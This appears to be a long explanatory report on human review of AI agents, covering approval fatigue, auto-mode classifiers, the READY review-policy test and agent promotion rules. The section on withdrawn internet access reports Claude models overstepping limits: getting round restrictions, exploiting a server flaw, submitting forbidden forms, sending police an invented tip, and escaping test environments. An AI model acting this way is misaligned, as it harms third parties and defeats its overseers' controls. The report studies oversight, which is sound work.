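The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even early on, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue cannot explain most of the failures, and shorter sessions would not have solved the problem.

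Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier catches 83% of those and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest. In 100,000 actions, it would block 83 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, a precision of 17%. That is lower than the 27% in the invented fraud test, but Claude usually needs only one more attempt after a false block. The 17 dangerous actions that get through matter more, and the user no longer sees a prompt for them.

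### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. At that level or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

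These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they do not give the risk of an ordinary session. In this invented example, auto mode has the better percentage but causes more harm.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

Anthropic does not say what share of each group its systems flagged, or how many sessions it graded. A gap of this size is just small enough to be due to chance if each group had 200 sessions, but not if each had 2,000. But the gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

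The users also differed, because auto mode was still optional in May and June. Those who chose it may have been more experienced or had safer tasks. The German breast screening study had the same problem, because radiologists chose which images to read with AI. The grader was also a model, so it may miss the same things the classifier misses, as at Meta. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by assigning the two modes at random and having people grade a sample from all sessions.

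Outside companies tested how well auto mode resists deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shared some of its successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest models, so this test provides little evidence of what the classifier adds.

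Every direct comparison between auto mode and manual approval comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code. Anthropic also reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, but early adopters may already have been more productive.

### Why people approve too much

Psychologists had described the problem long before coding agents existed. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on people who work with automated systems. In automation complacency, people monitor a system too little because it usually works, especially when other tasks compete for their attention. In automation bias, they follow its advice even when other information contradicts it. Experts were prone to both, and neither simple practice nor instructions reliably prevented them. A developer whose agent asks for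 permission during other work is in much the same position. The prompts also cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because the requests are constant and nearly always harmless.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 people who use coding agents, suggests that even developers who review code carefully often approve some actions with little scrutiny. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be chance. The share was higher among people who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who had not (43%), and a gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much each person used agents.

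People may also think they are more careful than they are. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 107 practitioners in which 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully and 33.6% admitted they had become less careful over time. Anthropic's testers were a different group, but if half of them had read the prompts carefully, they should have stopped far more than the 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands they did stop.

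Even a careful reader may not be able to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the action was approved automatically. In 31 the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command but not its effect on the files.

Plainer descriptions seem to help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, and the prompts described each action in everyday words. People who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the unwanted ones. They also had good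 reason to stay alert, because more than a third of the actions were unwanted, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that people's attention is limited, so a system that asks about everything can be less safe than one that asks five well-chosen questions. Yan's experiment tested a similar idea with a second group, for whom a model approved eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the user. Those ten included all seven unwanted actions, but users stopped only 53.9% of the seven, no better than the people who saw every prompt. The groups were small, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so fewer prompts could still help in a long session.

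### When a person's review adds safety

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required making a decision rather than creating something.

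Yan's second group fits this pattern, because people made the final decision and approved actions that the model had correctly flagged. A second approval step that can only block actions is safer, since nobody can use it to overrule a correct block. In Anthropic's test, it would have stopped another six dangerous commands, but only if developers had answered every prompt in the session.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Part of the gap must arise because a plan can be harmless and still not be what the user wants, so the two rates do not prove that people read plans more carefully. They do suggest that people can help by judging whether a plan fits the purpose of the task, which a developer knows and the classifier can only infer from a few messages. Wu and colleagues found that developers interrupt agents mostly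 because the work departs from what they wanted: 65% did so because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% did so because of a risky command.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why some checks need information from outside the agent's records. If two situations look identical in those records but only one matches the user's goal, a monitor that reads only the records cannot tell them apart. Someone has to supply the missing fact, such as whether a database is a test copy or the live one. Once a reliable source for that fact exists, software can do the checking.

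Li and colleagues also work out how far apart checks can be. If each step has at least a 95% chance of being right when the earlier steps were right, the chance that 13 steps in a row are all right is at least 0.95 to the power of 13, or 51%. An organisation that wants at least an even chance of no errors between checks therefore needs a check every 13 steps, or eight checks in a task of 100 steps. If each check corrects 99% of the errors that reach it, the risk that any check leaves an error behind is at most 4%. If each corrects only half, that limit rises to 89%, so frequent checks by an inattentive person provide little protection. Li and colleagues also want a check before any irreversible action, even if the last check was recent.

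Human review is therefore most useful for plans, unclear instructions and irreversible steps, provided the requests are rare and show what the action will do. Developers seem to want much the same. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous. People also need to check a sample of the actions the classifier approves, and planted test errors can show whether reviewers are still paying attention. Only 20% of the developers surveyed logged or audited what their agents did.

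### Withdrawing access to the internet

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, the tests it runs on its own models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

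Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases. One model used a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. Another was told to stop before submitting a form but submitted it several times, apparently because it expected one more confirmation page. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while working through example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal details but didn't cover submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic didn't discover the tip until 28 September, a delay the police called unacceptable.

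Anthropic considers the effects minimal and much less serious than the break-ins during cybersecurity tests that it had reported in July and September. After the break-ins, Anthropic introduced a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The classifier is stricter than auto mode, which lets Claude look for another route after a block. The October cases show the risk of letting a model look for another route. Auto mode's main defence against that risk is its limit of three blocks in a row.

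Finding such cases after the event is slow. Anthropic reported in September that its first search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in, which happened in January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. That is more than any team of people could read, so Anthropic depends on software to find its models' mistakes.

The suspension covered Anthropic's own evaluations, not its customers' sessions. Thirteen days later, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps. Internet access for evaluations will return once Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. In a test, Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases, but the company already knew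 about those cases. Stopping a set of cases that its engineers have never seen, like the one Apollo kept back, would be stronger grounds for restoring access.

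## READY: a test of how much human review an agent needs

Anthropic set the default for which of Claude's actions still go to a person, but an organisation that gives an agent its own work, such as auditing medical records, must decide this itself. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026), from the data company Scale AI and two American universities, proposes a procedure for making that decision, called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY). The procedure aims to find the review policy that reaches a required reliability at the lowest cost.

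### The cheapest policy that is good enough

A review policy, written π, is a rule for when a person steps in. Its reliability R(π) is the probability that the agent and the reviewers together handle a case successfully, and C(π) is the expected cost per case. The organisation sets a target reliability, Y, and solves this problem:

minimise C(π) subject to R(π) ≥ Y

READY picks the cheapest policy that meets the target. If none does, the agent is not ready for that work.

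The simplest policy is a confidence threshold like the one for injury codes. Let c be the automated share, a the agent's accuracy on those cases, and h the reviewers' success rate on the others. Then:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

The cost per case is the agent's cost plus (1 − c) times the cost of a review. If every review costs the same, the cheapest policy for a given agent is the one with the fewest reviews.

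In an invented example, two agents each handle 1,000 cases and get 730 right. Reviewers start with the cases each agent is least confident about and get 90% of the cases they review right.

| Cases reviewed | Agent A: errors among accepted answers | Agent A: reliability | Agent B: errors among accepted answers | Agent B: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.0% | 73.0% | 27.0% | 73.0% |
| 200 | 21.3% | 81.0% | 25.0% | 78.0% |
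| 400 | 15.0% | 87.0% | 22.5% | 82.5% |
| 600 | 10.0% | 90.0% | 20.0% | 86.0% |
| 800 | 5.0% | 91.0% | 17.5% | 88.5% |
| 1,000 | – | 90.0% | – | 90.0% |

On a graph of reliability against the number of reviews, both agents' curves start at 73% and end at 90%. Agent A's curve rises faster because most of its wrong answers have low confidence. It reaches 81% with 200 reviews, while agent B's needs about 330. Agent A's curve also peaks before the end, because its 200 most confident answers are 95% right and giving them to reviewers who are 90% right would add 10 errors.

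Researchers call this approach selective prediction. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) also calls the automated share coverage. When every error counts the same, its selective risk is the error rate among accepted answers. A risk–coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as the automated share grows, and a smaller area under the curve is better. Some models learn during training when to decline a question, so they have one level of coverage instead of a curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares them with other systems at that level.

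*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that if an organisation reviews the cases with the largest expected saving first, each review saves no more than the one before it. As in injury coding, the organisation should stop once a review costs more than the errors it prevents.

### Choosing on some cases, testing on others

READY has five steps.

1. The organisation defines success for the work, such as a correct verdict.
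2. It runs the agent on representative cases and records the answers, confidence scores and costs.
3. It uses one part of the cases to choose the cheapest policy that meets the target.
4. It freezes that policy.
5. It tests the policy on the remaining cases. The policy qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability is at or above the target.

The last step needs fresh cases because the best score on one sample is partly luck, as in the Bureau's search for a threshold. Suppose an organisation wants 76% reliability and tries ten policies whose true reliability is 74%. On 375 cases, each has about a 20% chance of scoring 76% or more. If the results are independent, there is an almost 90% chance that at least one policy does so, and the organisation would pick that policy. Policies that differ only in their threshold share many of the same answers, so the effect is smaller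 for them, but the best score still tends to overstate the chosen policy's true reliability.

Searching for the cheapest policy adds to the problem because it tends to select one that barely meets the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore required policies to beat the target by five percentage points on the first half of their data. With this margin, 95% of the chosen policies qualified on the second half, compared with only 46% without it.

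The open-weight model GLM-5.2 failed the test even with the margin. At a target of 76%, its policy sent only 10.9% of cases to people. Its measured reliability on the second half was 76.2%, but the lower bound was 72.5%. If an organisation in this position adjusts the threshold, it has to collect new cases for the next test, because the original cases would then be part of the search.

### Two agents with almost the same accuracy

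The study used 750 cases from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test built by much the same team. Sixteen AI systems answered questions about anonymised hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict of yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous", and stated its confidence as a percentage. Without any review, the systems were right on 65% to 76% of cases.

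On the 375 cases used for choosing a policy, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. Both then qualified at a 76% target, but GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of the test cases, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5.

The difference comes from how well each agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% by chance. In the half of cases where each agent was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 was right 79.2% of the time.

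The counts below, for the 375 test cases, follow from the paper's percentages.

| | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right without any review | 282 (75.2%) | 260 (69.3%) |
| Sent to people | 111 | 147 |
| Agent's errors among the cases sent to people | 50 | 65 |
| Errors left among accepted answers | 43 of 264 | 50 of 228 |
| Reliability if reviewers are right 90% of the time | 85.6% | 82.7% |

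Each threshold caught slightly more than half of its agent's errors, but Sonnet 5's needed 36 fewer reviews. Sonnet 5 was also about six points more accurate on the test cases (first row), although the two agents were tied on the cases used to set the thresholds. Accuracy therefore explains little of the difference in the amount of review, but it helps explain why Sonnet 5 ended up more reliable.

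The amount of review an agent needs also depends on chance differences in how it states its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, which left so few possible thresholds that it could qualify only by sending every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus was as accurate as MiniMax M3 and ranked its answers better, but it needed review on 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax M3, because the nearest threshold it could use overshot the target by 11 points. Comparing agents at several targets is fairer than comparing them at one.

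The cost of running the agents hardly changes the result. CliniCARE-Bench reports that Sonnet 5 cost $0.92 per case and GPT-5.4 cost $0.73. Over 100 cases, Sonnet 5 costs $19 more than GPT-5.4 but needs about ten fewer reviews, so it is cheaper overall if a review costs more than about $2.

### Sending people the cases they are better at

A threshold sends people the cases on which the agent is least confident, but as with injury reports, people may find those cases hard too. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas that lack pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its low confidence. The paper's alternative is learning to defer, in which the system learns from past decisions whether it or the person is likely to do better on each case.

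Suppose an agent is right on 60 of 100 rare cases and 85 of 100 common ones, while doctors are right on 50 of the rare cases and 97 of the common ones. The doctors have time to review 100 cases. Compared with the agent working alone, the team gets 12 more answers right if the doctors take the common cases, but 10 fewer if they take the rare ones, where the agent is less sure.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, applied this idea to photographs of the retina, which doctors use to detect eye disease caused by diabetes. They ranked the images by expected human error minus expected algorithm error. Doctors working alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the algorithm alone about 4%. The best division of the images between doctors and algorithm lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from using the doctors' freed time to have several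 of them look at each remaining image.

Madras and colleagues also proved that learning to defer becomes ordinary selective prediction if the person is equally accurate on every case. The READY study assumes this, so its policies cannot use what reviewers are especially good or bad at.

Learning those strengths requires records of human decisions on the same cases, and even these may not be enough. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) states the ideal rule: defer to the person whenever they are more likely to be right than the model. The system has to estimate when that is true, which gets harder as the person's expertise grows. If a doctor knows something about a patient that is missing from the record, the system cannot identify which cases would benefit from that knowledge.

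One of READY's checks suggests that confidence alone misses useful information. Chatrath and colleagues tried a second policy that sent people every "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous" verdict, along with other low-confidence answers. They expected it to waste reviewers' time, but it needed slightly less review on average than the confidence-only policy (48.9% of cases, against 53.0%). Those two verdicts were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for "yes" and "no", so the type of verdict helped to predict errors.

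### Guarantees about the answers nobody reads

READY's reliability figure covers the agent and the reviewers together. Other methods guarantee a limit only on the error rate among accepted answers, so they need no assumption about reviewers. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) traces the idea of such a guarantee for neural networks to 2017 work by Geifman and El-Yaniv.

A recent version appears in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026). The method uses any uncertainty score and a set of cases with known answers to calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold. It then picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the bound within the target. Suppose the target is 10% and one threshold accepts 300 answers, 24 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 8%, but the upper bound is about 11%, so the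 threshold fails. With 20 wrong answers, the bound is about 9.5% and the threshold passes.

The guarantee holds with high probability for new cases that resemble the ones used to set the threshold. It also applies only to the average across cases, so one group can have many more errors than the rest, as in the example of Meta's languages.

A guarantee cannot make a poor confidence score useful. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen-7B, on science questions with a 10% limit on errors. When the score was the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer, the model could answer only 0.9% of the questions. When the score came from the model checking its own answer, the share rose to 46.3%. The gain was modest on a second test, about common misconceptions.

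### Reviewers who existed only as an assumption

Nobody reviewed the cases that READY's policies sent to people. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right and then repeated the analysis with other values. The table gives the share of cases that each agent would send to people at the 76% target.

| Assumed success of reviewers | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
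| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

The gap between the agents nearly disappears with perfect reviewers and grows to 27 points with weak ones. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) makes a stronger assumption, that reviewers are always right, and lists it among its limitations. That assumption can be very wrong. Anthropic's testers, for example, approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

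READY reports the lowest reviewer success rate at which a chosen policy would still qualify. For the policies chosen under the 90% assumption, that rate is 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4. An organisation can compare these figures with its own reviewers' results.

The study's limited evidence on reviewers suggests that 90% accuracy is optimistic. In CliniCARE-Bench, two clinicians judged the same 25 cases and agreed on 80%. As with the injury coding experts, this disagreement limits their average accuracy, here to 90% at most. Low-confidence cases are probably harder. On 24 cases where three AI models had split two to one, clinicians agreed with the majority only 75% of the time. If reviewers were right on 75% of the cases the agents sent them, Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify, but GPT-5.4's would not.

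Those three models also supplied most of the reference standard, by majority vote. Clinicians decided only the 11 cases on which all three models disagreed. Two of the models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were among the 16 systems tested. Clinicians who checked a sample agreed with 64 of 70 majority verdicts, but they worked from the models' reports instead of searching the records themselves.

A confidence threshold also misses errors that the agent makes with high confidence. In one case, a patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen that nobody had tested for infection, so the correct verdict was "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 systems answered "yes" or "no" anyway, with 78% to 100% confidence. Seven of them ruled out the infection without a test result, a shortcut the benchmark forbids. If the agent must also avoid such shortcuts to succeed, the share of cases needing review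 rises to 41.6% for Sonnet 5 and 46.9% for GPT-5.4. According to the paper's text, neither agent would then be deployable, but its results table lists both as qualifying.

A 76% target is low for many uses, since it allows almost one wrong result in four. The study assumes people working alone would get 90% right, so the handover saves reviews by accepting more errors. At a target of 80%, people must review 41.6% of cases with Sonnet 5 and 59.2% with GPT-5.4. At 85%, every system sends more than 90% of cases to people, partly because of the study's design: 85% plus the five-point margin equals the reviewers' assumed success rate. The study also counts all errors equally, although READY lets an organisation add a separate limit on serious ones.

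The study covers one kind of work, done after the fact, with records from a single hospital. People would step in only after the agent had finished, so the researchers could apply many thresholds to the same saved answers. A coding agent is harder to test because a refusal changes what it does next, so every policy needs its own runs. Chatrath and colleagues leave large tests of that kind, and direct measurement of reviewers, to future work. Scale AI sells evaluation services and would benefit if companies adopted the procedure. A repeat by an independent team with real reviewers would therefore be more useful than further results from the same group.

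## Rules for promoting and demoting an AI system as evidence accumulates

READY tests a review policy once, on a fixed set of cases, but an agent in daily use keeps adding to its record. Several recent proposals set rules for when that record justifies promoting the agent to a level with less human review or demoting it to one with more.

### Rules tied to a track record

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes keeping a separate record for each of an agent's skills. The agent first watches people work, then moves through three tiers: drafts that stay in a sandbox, drafts that take effect once a person approves them, and independent work under monitoring. Once the agent is in the sandbox, each further promotion depends on its correction rate, the share of outputs people had to correct within a fixed-size window.

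- The rate must be lower than it was three windows earlier.
- It must also be at or below a fixed limit.
- If the organisation has a validated automatic scorer, enough of the outputs must pass it.
- A person must explicitly authorise the promotion.

Suppose each window holds 50 outputs, the limit is 5%, and people correct 10, 7, 5 and then 2 outputs in successive windows. The correction rate has fallen from 20% to 4%, so a person may authorise the promotion. However, a skill that never needs a correction can never meet the first condition, because its rate cannot fall below zero.

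*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes four trust tiers for agents that help release software. At T0 the agent only recommends. At T1 it acts after approval, at T2 it acts alone within narrow limits, and at T3 it acts freely, subject to a kill switch and continuous audit. Promotion to T1 requires 85% accuracy over 30 recommendations. T2 requires 90% agreement with human approvers over 50 actions, and T3 requires 95% success with no policy violations over 100 deployments.

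*AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth, 2025) proposes a measure to expose products sold as AI in which people secretly do most of the work. The coefficient is the share of decisions that the AI makes alone. In a shadow test before launch, people do the same tasks as the system without seeing its answers. Every disagreement counts as a task that needs a person, and the coefficient must reach a target such as 0.8.

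This test measures agreement with human reviewers, which is different from accuracy. If the Bureau of Labor Statistics had used it for occupation codes, a perfect system would have failed for disagreeing with the coders' mistakes, and a system that copied those mistakes would have passed.

A good record alone may not justify promotion. Zheng and colleagues describe two ExxonMobil systems that the company deliberately keeps one level below their capability. One could find and repair gaps in drilling data by itself, but a bad repair can corrupt other systems, so a person supervises it. The other could carry out tasks for oil field engineers but only gives advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. The company can later change what either system is allowed to do without reassessing its capability. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol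 (CHAP)* (2026) similarly standardises the evidence that organisations record in shadow, trial and production modes, but lets them set the thresholds.

### Which rules have governed real work

The best field evidence comes from customer support at the company T-Tech. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. The system first logged how operators worked, typically for a week. It then suggested actions, which operators accepted or corrected. Finally, it carried out actions that scored above a threshold. The team set the threshold so that operators would accept a target share, such as 90%, of the important actions that scored above it. At first, a person still checked the last step of every session.

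In a controlled comparison with about 15,000 customers in each group, the system completed 45% of sessions alone and cut operators' average time per customer from 227 to 139 seconds. Quality did not change significantly. In a separate comparison, removing the final check cut the time from 188 to 150 seconds. These results support the staged system as a whole, but the team did not compare promotion rules.

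*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair a large cloud provider's network. Before an agent is promoted, five measures must stay within their limits for a minimum period: success rate, time to resolution, unnecessary or wrong actions, rollbacks and human overrides. Malik, who works on Microsoft's Azure network, reports that the agents resolve over 90% of well-understood incidents, that fewer than 5% of repairs are unnecessary, and that none of the unnecessary ones affected customers. The paper gives neither the limits nor the number of incidents, so outsiders can't judge how much weight to give the absence of harm.

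The trust tiers have had a much weaker test. Baqar and colleagues promoted their agent on a fixed schedule, with two weeks at T0, two at T1 and four at T2. It never reached T3. They call the results "anonymized/simulated", and the share of the agent's decisions that people overrode is 12.6% in their table but 14.3% in their text. Either rate would put agreement below the 90% that T2 requires, although the figures may cover all eight weeks.

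Mairittha and colleagues report one system that rose from 0.45 to 0.85 after three rounds of re-engineering, but they don't say how many tasks it handled. Weber and Taneja's pilot, which used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and a language model as judge, tested recovery from drift but not promotion. In *HAIF*, Bara (2026) sets out detailed rules for teams that work with AI and leaves field tests to future work.

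### What 30, 50 and 100 cases can show

The thresholds for the trust tiers are less strict than they look because the samples are small. The table shows the lowest passing score for each promotion and the true rates compatible with it at 95% confidence.

| Promotion | Lowest passing score | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|
| T0 to T1 | 26 of 30 | 70% to 95% |
| T1 to T2 | 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
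| T2 to T3 | 95 of 100 | 89% to 98% |

An agent that is right 80% of the time has a 26% chance of passing the first test, while one that is right 85% of the time, and so should pass, has a 48% chance of failing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore calls for a power analysis before any promotion, to calculate how many cases the test needs to tell a good system from a bad one.

Rare violations need far more cases. If the true violation rate is p and deployments are independent, the chance of n clean deployments is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

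(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

When no violations have occurred, the rule of three sets the upper limit on the true violation rate, at 95% confidence, at about 3 divided by the number of cases. No violations in 100 deployments is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an organisation needs about 3,000 clean cases, or about 4,750 cases in total if one has a violation. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on early medical trials, gives a formula for other confidence levels. At 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6, so the same limit requires about 4,600 clean cases.

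At 3.2 deployments a day, the rate in Baqar's results table, 3,000 deployments would take more than two and a half years. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* acknowledges that a system may never produce enough observations to assess some rare and serious failures. It requires a person to confirm every destructive operation, such as deleting a whole branch of code.

A clean record is also weaker evidence when monitoring is less thorough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which applies the rule of three to drug trials, recommends checking how thorough the search for harm was. If monitoring catches only half of all violations, 100 apparently clean deployments are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 6%.

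### Checking until the system passes

Retesting an agent until it passes weakens the test. If a team gives the agent that is right 80% of the time another 30 decisions after each failure, it has a 77% chance of passing within five attempts and a 95% chance within ten. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers rerun an analysis until the result looks significant. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) point out in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that a team makes the same mistake when it watches a dashboard and releases the agent once the number looks good.

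A sequential test lets the team check the results after every case. One version works like a series of bets against the claim that the agent is right at most 85% of the time. The team hopes the true figure is 95%.

1. The score starts at 1.
2. Each right answer multiplies it by 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12.
3. Each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.05 / 0.15, or one third.
4. The team promotes the agent if the score reaches 20.

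For an agent that is right exactly 85% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.85 × 1.118 + 0.15 × 0.333 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If more than one in 20 such agents ever reached a score of 20, the average score across all of them when the test stopped would be above 1, which is impossible. The chance of a false promotion is therefore at most 5%, however often the team checks the score. An agent needs 27 right answers in a row to reach 20, and about ten more right answers for each error.

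An agent that is right 95% of the time passes the sequential test after about 58 sessions on average. Bhardwaj and colleagues compare this with 184 sessions for a fixed-length test, but the 184 comes from a very cautious general formula. A fixed test of 60 sessions that allows four errors would pass a 95%-accurate agent 82% of the time and an 85%-accurate agent only 4% of the time. The sequential test's main advantage is that the team can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

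The test can still fail if the cases are too similar, because 27 copies of one easy request provide little more evidence than one. Bhardwaj and his co-authors give an extreme example in which every case has the same outcome, and the chance of a false promotion rises from 5% to 50%.

A team that tries many versions needs a stricter test too. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (2026), a paper on automated trading strategies, divides one allowance for false promotions among all the candidates. If ten versions share a 5% allowance equally, each must reach a score of 200, which takes 48 answers for a version that gets every one right.

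### Matching trust to the record

*Trust in Automation* (John Lee and Katrina See, 2004) describes two harms of poorly calibrated trust. People who trust a system too much rely on it when they should not, and people who trust it too little don't use it when it would help.

Lee and See also distinguish resolution from specificity. Resolution is how closely differences in trust follow differences in capability. A manager who relies equally on a system that is right 70% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity means that trust applies to a particular function at a particular time. Keeping a separate record of recent work for each skill encourages specificity.

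Bayes' rule shows how much each new batch of results should change an estimate. Suppose an organisation's experience with similar systems suggests 80% accuracy, and the organisation gives this belief the same weight as ten observed cases. It starts its count at 8 right and 2 wrong, then adds each new result.

| Evidence so far | Right | Wrong | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 8 | 2 | 80% |
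| First batch: 26 of 30 right | 34 | 6 | 85% |
| Second batch: 45 of 50 right | 79 | 11 | 88% |
| Third batch: 35 of 50 right | 114 | 26 | 81% |

The first two batches match the lowest passing scores for T1 and T2. After the first batch, the probability that accuracy is above 85% is 54%. After the second, it is 80%, so an organisation that wants to be 95% sure needs more evidence.

The third batch was only 70% right, but the estimate stays at 81% because the earlier successes count as much as the new results. That is reasonable if the bad batch was due to chance. If a new model produced that batch, the organisation should go back to the starting belief and add only the third batch, which gives 72%.

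### What should reset the record

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes the validity of evidence from its applicability. A test can be sound but not apply to the system now in use.

A new model version is the clearest example of a change that earlier evidence may not cover. Bhardwaj's certificates apply only to the model versions, mix of tasks and arrangement of agents in the test. Shajari also includes changes to prompts, tools and memory, which can alter an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same.

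Frequent resets make strong evidence hard to collect. If the supplier replaces the model every two months and the agent handles 3.2 deployments a day, each version handles only about 195 cases. Even with no violations, that record cannot rule out a violation rate of 1.5%. One remedy is to run each new version on saved cases with known answers. *Soei* (2026), a framework for coding agents, uses such replays and demotes an agent for a type of task if an upgrade pushes an error measure past its limit. Replays are quick, but they cannot show how the new version will handle kinds of request missing from the saved cases.

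New kinds of item usually call for partly reducing the system's autonomy, even if the system itself has not changed. When COVID-19 cases appeared in 2020, the Bureau sent them to people and let its model keep coding the rest. In Shajari's example, a company has tested a trading agent in calm markets, and then prices swing violently. The company can lower the agent's trading limits, require approval for each trade or accept only recommendations until it has evidence from similar conditions.

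When the rules change, answers that were right under the old rules can become wrong, as happened with the Bureau's new injury classification in 2023. Experts can rescore a sample of old answers under the new rules to see which parts of the record still apply.

### When corrections fall

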